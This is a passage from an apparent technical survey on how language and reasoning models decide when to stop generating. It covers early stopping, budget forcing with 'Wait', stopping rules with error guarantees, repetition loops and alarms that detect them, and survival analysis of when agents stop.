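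Lee tested this in both directions on 500 images. He made the original model stop earlier, until its recall (the share of real objects it named) matched that of each trained version, and measured how much of the reduction in false mentions this reproduced. He then gave the trained versions a negative bias, down to −10, to see whether stopping later would bring the missing objects back.

| Model | False share of object mentions | Recall | Words | Reduction reproduced by stopping the original earlier | Lost recall regained by stopping later |
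|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 61% | 2% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 77% | 9% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 86% | 4% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | Too uncertain | 58% |

The continuation test rules out earlier stopping as the main thing RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR learned, even though stopping the original model early reproduces most of their benefit. A bias of −10 divides the odds of stopping by about 22,000, yet 94% to 96% of the object mentions it added to these three models' captions repeated objects already named. The original model's captions of the same images named almost half of the objects that the three models had missed.

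RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's, so it skipped most of its missing objects partway through rather than losing them by stopping early. The omissions resemble early stopping because the trained models mostly drop objects that the original mentions late. They left out 3% to 7% of the real objects from the first third of the original's list and 36% to 51% of those from the last third.

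The figures depend on the benchmark. On another set of images, early stopping reproduced only 20% of the reduction for RLAIF-V, but all of it for CSR. Only HA-DPO regained much of the recall it had lost, but it had lost little. A bias strong enough to restore all of it made 61% of its captions reach the 512-token cap.

### Appending "Wait"

With reasoning models, researchers usually intervene on the token that ends the reasoning section. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and controlled how long it reasoned with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token when the budget runs out. To lengthen it, the software suppresses that token when the model produces it and appends "Wait".

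Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gain was two problems, well within what chance could produce. Suppressing the token twice without adding a word did not improve accuracy on these problems. Suppressing it too often led to repetitive loops instead of further reasoning.

Later studies found that the effect varies by model, task and amount of forcing. Ghosal and colleagues applied the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) lengthened the same model's reasoning on AIME problems from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy fell steadily. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025)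 found little change for a 14-billion-parameter model and sometimes a loss for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), repeated requests to continue improved results modestly in maths but worsened them on a science benchmark. The final answer rarely changed after the first few requests.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the spread of a model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line, and the correct one is some distance from the model's usual answer. A little more spread makes the correct answer easier to reach, but a lot scatters the answers too widely. They found that the model's answers became more varied as its reasoning got longer. But the comparison with points on a line is loose, because a maths answer is usually right or wrong, however close it is.

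Simple arithmetic may explain some of the mixed results. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and forced continuation corrects a share c of the wrong answers but spoils a share a of the right ones. The net gain is

(1 − p) × c − p × a.

At 50% accuracy, continuing helps if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones, but at 87% the correction rate has to be nearly seven times the spoiling rate. Forcing every response to continue can therefore lower accuracy even if many of the wrong responses stopped too soon. A fair test would report c and a separately, since the net change in accuracy can be zero when both are large.

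Some gains also have nothing to do with premature stops. *SkillFactory* (2025) gave three models 4,096 tokens, added a cue and let them continue to 8,192. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points on a number puzzle and changed by between −1.7 and +0.5 points on grade-school maths. Part of the improvement came from the cue breaking repetition loops, where the model was still generating text when the software intervened.

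The choice of word seems to matter less than the model and task. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a special token to replace "Wait". The token produced larger gains where "Wait" already helped and no significant gain where it didn't. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, also report that "Wait" helps in some cases and not in others across model families.

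### Cutting the reasoning short

Forcing an answer can show whether an unfinished response had already solved the problem. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compared forced answers from Qwen3.5-4B with responses that had to finish on their own within the same number of tokens. At the tightest budget in one comparison, accuracy was 9.4% with forcing and 0.6% without. At a much larger budget, it was 69.4% with forcing and 65.0% without.

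*ThinkBit* (2026) ran the same test on versions of Qwen3-1.7B that had been compressed to save memory. On 500 competition maths problems, the uncompressed model scored 82.4% when forced to answer after 4,000 tokens and 90.2% when left to run for up to 32,000, so the extra reasoning helped. For one compressed version, Q2_K, the scores were 43.2% and 27.8%. Q2_K could solve more problems than its score when left to run suggested, but it often failed to finish.

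Even well-functioning models often reason past a correct answer. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) inserted the end-of-thinking token after every sentence of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning and recorded the answer each time. Picking the best stopping point in hindsight raised average accuracy across maths and tool-use tasks by 8 points and cut reasoning tokens by 72%.

Such hindsight figures are too optimistic, because someone who knows the right answer can also pick a point where the model guessed it by luck. If a model had a 2% chance of guessing correctly at each of 50 points, independently, it would be right at least once 64% of the time. Successive answers to one problem are closely related, so luck inflates the actual figures less than this. The inflation is greatest for questions with few possible answers.

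Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested ten practical stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks. They recorded each model's full reasoning once and replayed it to test most methods on the same text. The table gives accuracy for R1-Qwen3-8B. In the hindsight column, reasoning stops at the smallest of 12 budgets that gives a correct answer. The DEER method stops reasoning when the model's confidence in a short trial answer is high.

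| Task | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Best budget in hindsight | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 26.9% | 76.6% | 85.3% | 72.7% |
| Coding | 19.1% | 38.2% | 51.4% | 36.5% |
| Factual questions | 49.4% | 54.0% | 73.0% | 56.5% |

The hindsight gain is largest for the factual questions, many of which have only two possible answers. A model that guessed at random at each of the 12 budgets would almost always get such a question right at least once, so the 19-point gain is weak evidence of late stopping.

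No method did well everywhere. One kept accuracy close to that of full reasoning but saved hardly any tokens, while the more aggressive ones lost a lot of accuracy. For Qwen3.5-4B on factual questions, DEER scored 46.5%, below the 52.4% the model reached without reasoning.

In the two models examined most closely, the most common failure was stopping before the reasoning had reached a reliable answer. In other cases the method waited too long, and the reasoning moved away from a correct answer and never returned to it. In some responses the forced answer kept switching between right and wrong. Nguyen and colleagues examined switches in such responses and found that about 40% happened while the written reasoning still favoured the same answer, so waiting for the answer to settle isn't a safe rule.

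To check that these reversals didn't come from the stopping methods, they also forced exits at random points and sampled eight answers at each. Accuracy rose on average with more reasoning. Within single responses, accuracy fell back more often than sampling noise would explain, though the average excess was only 1.2 percentage points.

A forced stop doesn't always end the reasoning. After nearly half of the early exits, Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained signs of further reasoning, such as "wait" or a new thinking marker, while gpt-oss-20b's almost never did. The word search used to find these signs can mistake ordinary text for reasoning, but where the reasoning does continue, the test hasn't measured an early stop. A separate model also scored how well the retained reasoning justified each correct answer, and the scores were lower than for full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons.

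### Stopping rules with error guarantees

Most early-exit methods stop when some measure of confidence crosses a threshold that the developer has to choose. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) choose it using test questions with known answers, to keep errors below a limit ε. Their rule has two thresholds. Reasoning ends with an answer if confidence rises above the upper threshold, and without an answer if confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the response gets longer, so a response that makes no progress is eventually cut off.

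The loss for the upper threshold is 1 if the response stops there with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The loss for the lower threshold is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which a forced answer would have been correct. The method adds a safety margin to account for the small number of test questions, so that the average loss on new questions stays below ε with high probability over the choice of test questions.

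The average runs over all questions, including those where the rule never stops the model. If ε is 5% and only 10% of responses stop at the upper threshold, half of those early answers may be wrong. The upper loss also counts answers that would have been wrong even with full reasoning, so it doesn't measure the accuracy lost by stopping. The lower loss can understate the drop in accuracy. If a response would have been correct only in the last three of ten remaining steps, cutting it off prevents a correct answer but counts as a loss of only 0.3.

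The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that the average loss changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. Nguyen and colleagues' reversals show how the second assumption could fail. A stricter upper threshold makes the model reason for longer, and in some responses it loses a correct answer during the extra reasoning. In experiments, the limit held when the test questions were maths and the new ones science, or the reverse. Moving from short responses to long ones caused problems, mainly for the lower threshold, whose shape depends on response length.

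The stopping rule in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses no test questions. It works like a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. After each chunk of reasoning, it bets that the confidence signal is above its slow-moving average. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λφ, where λ is the share of wealth staked and φ is the signal minus its average, limited to between −1 and 1. The model has to answer once the wealth reaches 1/α, or 10 if α is 0.1. A parallel series of bets on a falling signal determines when to give up.

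If φ is zero or negative on average, whatever has happened so far, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, however often we check. This is an advantage over a test designed for one fixed moment, because a stopping rule checks again after every chunk.

However, the bound applies to the signal, not the answer. The signal that worked best counts how many chunks in a row have produced the same trial answer, so a wrong answer repeated eight times scores as high as a right one. At α = 0.1, about 26% of all responses stopped on a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given the right one. At α = 0.01, about 13% did. Lowering α makes stopping more cautious, but α isn't an error rate, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

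The assumption about φ also fails in practice. If it held, the average final wealth would be at most 1, but estimates across 12 combinations of model and dataset ranged from 158 to 1,118, probably because a moving average lags behind any signal that rises steadily. Lee and colleagues prove a looser bound for such cases, α times the average wealth. Even the lowest estimate gives a bound of 15.8 at α = 0.1 and 1.58 at α = 0.01, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

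The rule can still be useful. With at most half of the tokens, it reached an average accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 44.1% for the best two-threshold version of Conformal Thinking, which was tested on 50 questions per setting. When both methods could stop early only to answer, not to give up, the gap narrowed to 56.7% versus 54.5%. Full reasoning reached 72.6%.

### Whether the stopping probability gave a signal

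Judged by task success, these reasoning models seem to stop too late more often than too early. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that in over half of the responses they studied, the correct answer appeared before the last step. In one response, the correct answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote 452 more. Some of this extra text may be useful checking, since a first answer isn't guaranteed to be right. Early stops are harder to count because the "Wait" experiments mostly report net changes of a few points.

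Song and colleagues use a practical rule to test whether the model's own probabilities can identify better places to stop. The rule ends the reasoning at a sentence boundary if the end-of-thinking token is nearly as likely as the most likely alternative. For most models, they require it to be at least 90% as likely. Under greedy decoding, this is the same as adding a small constant to that token's logit at sentence boundaries only.

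In four of six models, the rule cut reasoning tokens by 8% to 19% on maths and science while average accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less, so the probabilities had correctly indicated when those models could stop. But for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the rule cut tokens by 26.5% and lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.7%, with a drop of about ten points on the 2024 AIME. Choosing stopping points in hindsight had cut that model's tokens on maths by 54% while raising accuracy. Even allowing for lucky guesses, the stopping probability probably gave no earlier sign in many of the cases where the model stopped late. The cutoff also had to differ between models. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the end-of-thinking token needed to be only about 8% as likely as the competing token, so the same stopping probability doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

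Huang and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that models have implicit information about when to stop. They argue that ordinary sampling hides it because the end-of-thinking token can have a low probability even at the end of a good, short line of reasoning. They searched among several candidate lines of reasoning and kept those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 maths problems, accuracy was 92% with this search and 84% with ordinary sampling, and the average length was 2,609 tokens rather than 3,419. But the search also changes what the model writes before it stops, so the improvement may come from better reasoning as much as from better timing.

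A model can stop late and still be calibrated to the reasoning texts it learned from, if those texts usually continue with checks after the answer appears. To test how the stopping probability relates to task success, one could group points in the reasoning by that probability, force an exit at a random half of the points in each group and let the rest continue. If the probability is a good guide, forced exits should reduce accuracy most where the probability is low and little or not at all where it is high.

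## Observing runaway generation and testing alarms for it

Reasoning models often stop later than they need to, and some responses never stop on their own. These responses usually loop, repeating a word, a sentence or a line of argument until they reach the token cap.

*EPIKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) shows a typical case. A model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. It found the right answer, 2220, about halfway through, restated it 279 times and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the cap of 8,192 tokens.

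### How often models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured loop rates on AIME competition problems. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest.

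In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 700 prompts that tend to provoke loops. Some ask for long division to hundreds of digits, and others for every move in a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The table gives the share of responses that looped.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
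| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51% | 25% | 19% |

Higher temperatures usually helped, but not for every model. They worked best against repeated sentences. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the first row, the share of responses that repeated sentences in a loop fell from 61% to 4%, while the share that repeated digits in a loop fell only from 31% to 15%.

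These rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. At a temperature of 0.6, the same model looped in 7% of its responses to AIME problems and 7.5% of those to graduate-level questions from many disciplines. With their thinking modes on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, looped on about 5% of the provoking prompts and on none of the other questions.

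Some of the digit loops may also be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count any run of repeating digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping across their models. In Duan and colleagues' results at a temperature of 0.6, though, the looping rate fell from 62% to 56% to 50% as the distilled Qwen models grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. For Qwen3 models of similar sizes, it stayed near 30%. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of runs that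 had not yet collapsed into repetition at each step, which is a survival function with the start of a loop as the event. Larger models went longer before looping.

### Why loops start

Pipis and colleagues argue that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it couldn't loop seven times as often as the teacher. To study how such errors produce loops, they trained small transformers to find a path through a graph, a task in which they could define progress and repetition precisely.

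In one experiment, five paths lead away from a junction and only one reaches the goal. At the junction, the next step in the training data is the right path with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but the model can't learn which path is right, so it divides the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Returning is then the most likely single step, and greedy decoding keeps choosing it. Under greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. In general, if a model can't distinguish the right step from n − 1 others, and the easy step has probability p, the right step gets only (1 − p)/n.

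The second experiment removed this difficulty. In the training examples, each attempt took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start if it failed. The model learned probabilities close to one fifth, but its small errors persisted over time, and its top choice at the junction was the same as on the previous visit 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same paths and succeeded in only 44% of cases. At every higher temperature tested, the success rate was about 99%.

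Raising the temperature fixes the second problem but only hides the first. In a version of the first task whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the model still took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, OpenThinker3 rarely looped on AIME problems at high temperatures, but its responses remained much longer than its teacher's. A low loop rate at high temperature is therefore weak evidence that a model stops well.

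The evidence linking these graphs to real models is mainly a few examples. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. When Pipis and colleagues gave its teacher the text just before the loop, the teacher continued and made substantial progress. Since both models had the same text, this suggests that the student's probabilities caused the loop.

Duan and colleagues looked for triggers in the text. Before a loop of repeated sentences, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent and received more of the model's attention. The model also tended to restate the same ideas in new wording before it began to repeat itself exactly. Duan and colleagues conclude that attention to these words drives the loops, but comparing 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones can't establish this, because a problem that the model can't solve could cause both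 the heavier use of these words and the loop.

### What keeps a loop going

Once the text repeats, the model's attention helps keep it repeating. Duan and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the first few tokens of the context and on the most recent ones. In a loop, the recent tokens are all copies of the same passage, so the model assigns a higher probability to another copy. Xu and colleagues describe a similar process, in which some parts of the attention mechanism stay fixed on a short stretch of recent text.

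Very little repetition in the training data may be enough to produce this growing confidence. Pipis and colleagues reused their first graph task but replaced one training example in a thousand with one that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. Each return to the start makes it more likely that the current text is one of these rare examples. By Bayes' rule, a perfect learner's probability of going back would be 0.30 at the first visit to the junction, 0.60 after four returns and 0.96 after six. The trained model's probability of going back also rose towards 1.

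Both studies tracked the model's confidence in the repeated text rather than its stopping probability, but that confidence sets an upper limit on it. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9999, the stop tokens together have at most 0.0001. If that held at every token, at least two thirds of loops would continue for another 4,000 tokens under plain sampling. Duan and colleagues found that the unpredictability of the next token dropped towards zero as soon as a loop began, so the real stopping probability may be far lower. Greedy decoding or strict truncation removes even this small chance of stopping.

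### Loops and slow answers

A response that reaches the cap could be stuck in a loop, or it could be a good answer that needed more room. Kolawole and Smith encountered this question while studying how to save memory. As a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token, and some systems discard some of it when it takes up too much space. Kolawole and Smith tested two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 495 competition maths problems, using greedy decoding and a cap of 8,192 tokens.

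Even with the full memory store, the Llama version reached the cap without an answer on 89 problems and finished with a wrong answer on 60. For the Qwen version, the counts were 55 and 49. When the store was limited to 1,024 tokens, chosen without regard to what the model was currently using, the Llama version reached the cap on 122 problems and still finished with a wrong answer on 60. An audit that runs a model with the full store could miss these extra failures to stop in a deployed system that limits it.

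Doubling the cap helps distinguish between the two explanations. On the maths problems, most responses that had reached the original cap also reached the doubled one, and accuracy hardly changed. Kolawole and Smith also doubled the cap, this time with the full store, from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens for 12 capped responses to graduate-level science questions. Eleven reached the new cap, and the other stopped with a wrong answer.

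That is one stop in roughly 190,000 extra tokens, or an estimated hazard of about 5 in a million per token. A heavy tail doesn't easily explain such a low hazard. Under the earlier power law with α = 1, each response that reaches one cap has an even chance of reaching a cap twice as long, so the chance that at least 11 of 12 would do so is about 0.3%. The sample is small, though. Greedy decoding also makes an exact loop hard to escape, so capped responses might finish more often at higher temperatures.

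If most capped responses in logs from such systems are loops, it makes more sense to fit a survival model with completion and the start of a loop as competing events than to treat the capped responses as censored. This requires knowing when each loop began, which an ordinary log of lengths doesn't record.

### Scoring an alarm by when it goes off

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, recorded these starting points and used them to test alarms. Their protocol, PREWARN, scores three tasks separately. Classification is judging, after a response ends, whether it looped. Detection is noticing a loop that is already under way, and early warning is raising an alarm before the loop begins.

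Three chat models (Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts covering maths, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Responses were sampled with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, and were capped at 4,096 tokens. A response counted as looping only if the repetition continued until the cap.

Claude Sonnet 5 read every capped response, decided whether it looped and quoted the text where the loop began. The onset is the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible. Human reviewers then checked all the capped responses in the test sets. They agreed with 97% to 99% of the verdicts that a response looped, and kept Claude's onset for 74% of these responses from Apertus, 87% from Mistral and 92% from Llama. Each response had only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often two people would agree on an onset.

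Each alarm gives every token a score between 0 and 1 and goes off at the first token whose score reaches a threshold τ. De Negri and colleagues set τ on separate validation responses. They chose the lowest value at which the share of healthy responses with an alarm stayed within a false-alarm budget β:

τ = min{τ : healthy responses with an alarm ≤ β × all healthy responses}.

This requirement is strict because a single high score anywhere in a healthy response counts as a false alarm. If at most 5% of healthy responses may trigger a false alarm, an alarm that went off at random could flag only about one token in 10,000.

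Six of the alarms need no training. One reads only the length and goes off at the last token of a response that reaches the cap. Three measure repetition in the text, and two measure how confidently the model predicts its tokens. The other alarms are linear probes, which read the model's internal state at each token. De Negri and colleagues trained them on responses in which the onset was marked, so that they would go off starting 256 tokens before it. A frozen probe reads the internal state of the unmodified model. Training an adapted probe also adjusts a copy of the layers below it, which makes the signal easier to read but requires a second pass through those layers.

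### Why a perfect classifier can give no warning

The usual metric for classification is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The rule that uses only length had an AUROC of at least 0.9988 on all three models. This is almost inevitable, because every looping response reaches the length cap by definition and hardly any healthy ones do. But the rule raises an alarm only at the last token, too late to shorten the response.

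The AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm fires early, because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. When De Negri and colleagues erased every score except the highest in each response, the AUROC stayed the same but almost every early warning disappeared.

In a similar case they cite from medicine, a hospital system for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Much of its apparent skill came from recognising patients who already met those criteria.

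The table gives the results at a false-alarm budget of 5%. The timing rows include only the looping responses that set off an alarm. The probes set off an alarm on at least 99% of looping responses.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test responses that looped | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| AUROC of the length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC of the frozen probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
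| First alarm before the onset: random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| First alarm before the onset: best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| First alarm before the onset: frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| First alarm before the onset: adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Median first alarm: frozen probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Median first alarm: adapted probe | 232 tokens before | 182 tokens before | 44 tokens after |

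On Apertus and Llama, the probes raised alarms before most loops, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. The untrained rules did little better than random alarms. On Mistral, the median alarm came after the onset for both probes. Their flags also did not become more frequent as the loop approached, so Mistral's internal state may contain little sign of a loop until it begins.

Some of the early warnings may depend on response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after most healthy responses have ended, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that a response is long. All the probes flagged healthy responses more often as the responses got longer.

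The warnings also carried over poorly to new kinds of prompts. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the probes hadn't seen in training, the frozen probe warned before 46% of loops on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and its median alarm came after the onset on all three models. The adapted probe did better, and on Apertus it warned before all 24 loops.

### When a late alarm is good enough

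The false-alarm budget has a large effect on timing. The table shows when the frozen probe's median alarm went off.

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 tokens after | 250 tokens after | 300 tokens after |
| 5% | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| 10% | 253 tokens before | 368 tokens before | 57 tokens after |

At a budget of 1%, the median alarm was late on every model. This hardly matters to an operator who only wants to save tokens, because the median loop ran for about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens before it hit the cap, and stopping it 300 tokens after the onset still saves roughly nine tenths of it. An untrained rule may be enough for this purpose. At a 5% budget, a count of repeated phrases caught 99% of the loops on Apertus, with a median delay of 187 tokens, but only 81% on Llama.

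An early warning is more valuable when the aim is to rescue the answer, because the software can intervene before the text starts to reinforce itself. Duan and colleagues tested inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, 80% of responses finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens when the software inserted the instruction after sentences had repeated, and 88% did when it inserted the instruction at an early warning. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct. Xu and colleagues act only after a loop has begun, by deleting the repeated passage from the model's stored information about earlier tokens. This reduced the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops, so late intervention can also work.

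### Most alarms can be false

A false-alarm budget of 5% sounds low, but it doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are right. Suppose 3% of responses loop and an alarm catches 90% of them. Out of 1,000 responses, 30 loop and 27 of these set off the alarm. Of the 970 healthy responses, 5% also set it off, which is about 48. The share of alarms that are true is

(0.03 × 0.90) / (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 36%.

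Stopping every response that set off the alarm would cut off nearly two good answers for each loop it stopped. Reducing the false-alarm budget to 1% with the same detection rate would raise the share of true alarms to about 74%. However, a stricter budget tends to delay alarms, as the PREWARN results show. An operator can cut off fewer good answers by checking the text for repetition before stopping a response.

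The same calculation gives 37% for the frozen probe on the Apertus test responses, where the probe caught every loop and raised an alarm on 5.6% of healthy responses. It gives just over 60% for Llama and Mistral, mostly because these models looped more often. Some false alarms may be justified, because De Negri and colleagues count a response as healthy if it loops for a while and then stops by itself.

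A test set with equal numbers of looping and healthy responses hides this problem. Duan and colleagues used such sets to test an alarm that reads the model's internal state after each sentence. A classifier gives sentence i a score x(i), and the alarm keeps a running total:

S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + x(i) − r),

where r is the average score in normal text. Isolated high scores fade away, while a series of them builds up. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

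Depending on the model, the alarm warned before 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 3% of responses looped, even the best of these rates would produce about 23 correct early warnings and more than 230 false alarms per 1,000 responses. An operator who acted on every alarm would interrupt at least ten normal responses for each loop correctly predicted.

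### The stopping probability as an alarm

None of De Negri and colleagues' six untrained rules uses the stopping probability, and neither does Duan and colleagues' alarm. Xu and colleagues' alarm doesn't use it either, and instead combines word variety, how well the text compresses and the model's confidence in its top token. It is therefore unclear how well an alarm based on the stopping probability, the most direct survival-based approach, would work.

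An alarm that adds up a response's stopping probabilities and goes off when the sum gets too high would miss most loops. Under plain sampling, fewer than 1% of responses can reach a sum of 5 or more without stopping. A loop lasts because the stopping probability is tiny, not because the software keeps drawing other tokens despite a high one, so the sum hardly grows during a loop.

A better alarm would trigger on unusually low stopping probabilities. These probabilities are close to zero in the middle of any sentence, so the alarm would have to check them only where responses often end, such as at full stops and paragraph breaks, and compare each one with those of healthy responses at similar places and lengths.

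An alarm based on the stopping probability would probably be better at detecting loops than at warning of them before they start. Inside a loop, the stopping probability is low because the model assigns almost all of the probability to the repeated text. The two rules based on confidence rely on the same change, and their median alarms came about 350 to 960 tokens after the onset. The new alarm could warn early only if the stopping probability at sentence ends also fell before the onset, perhaps while the model was repeating its ideas in new words. PREWARN needs only a score for each token and a marked onset, so researchers could test this by adding the stopping probability as a seventh untrained rule.

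## Stopping hazards in tool-using agents

An agent works in steps, each usually a message and the tool result that follows. It can end every message in a sensible place and still end the run too early or too late. We can model when the run ends by counting time in steps and treating the decision to answer, declare the task finished or give up as the event. The hazard can then depend on what the agent has found as well as how long it has been working.

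A language model's output gives the probability of a stop token, but no single number in it gives the chance that an agent will finish at a given step, because the agent can say it is finished in many ways, often after several paragraphs of reasoning. Researchers therefore estimate that chance from many recorded runs, usually with a regression.

### Agents that can wait for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent answers either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating, which the paper calls a "claim", earns one point and ends the run, while waiting until the end earns two. The event is therefore taking a smaller reward early rather than completing a task.

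The prompts combined four factors in 64 ways. They included or omitted the agent's age and taste for sweets, showed or hid what other agents had done, and required or allowed the agent to question itself before choosing. Eight models produced 84,540 runs.

For the regression, the researchers turned the runs into a table with one row for each agent and step. An agent that claims at its fifth step supplies four rows with the outcome 0 and one with the outcome 1. An agent that never claims supplies only zeros, and the analysis censors it at step 20. If h is the hazard for a given agent at step t, the model is

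log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + x·β.

The left side is the log odds of claiming. α(t) is a separate baseline for each step, so the hazard can follow any pattern over time. x lists the agent's conditions and its language model, and β gives the effect of each on the log odds. The likelihood has the same product form as for stop tokens, so fitting an ordinary logistic regression to this table is a survival analysis.

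About one run in six ended in a claim. About 6% of agents claimed at the first opportunity, and the hazard was low after that. The average run lasted about 16.5 steps. The table gives the main coefficients as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means a higher hazard. The right-hand column comes from *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, which used only one of the eight models.

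| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone |
|---|---|---|
| Child rather than adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior rather than adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets rather than craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets rather than craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Must question itself rather than may | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Can't see other agents rather than can | 0.99 | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 8.65 has a large effect over a whole run. If adults had a hazard of 0.5% at every step, about 10% of them would claim within 20 steps. Children would have a hazard of 4.2%, and about 57% of them would claim in the same number of steps.

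The pooled figures obscure differences between models. Hiding the other agents' choices lowered the odds of claiming by 22% for Gemini but by only 1% across all models combined, so it probably raised them for some other model. The models also differ in how often and when they claim. GPT-4o-mini almost never claimed, Gemini claimed mostly in the first few steps, and the hazard for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small rose again after step 14. The regression can't represent the differences in timing because it gives every model the same baseline pattern α(t) and only moves it up or down.

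A claim is also not clearly a failure. An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets may be playing its role well when it eats the marshmallow. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the craving from the prompts, nearly every agent waited to the end. The large coefficients therefore mostly measure how closely the models follow a role.

### Whether useless results make stopping likelier

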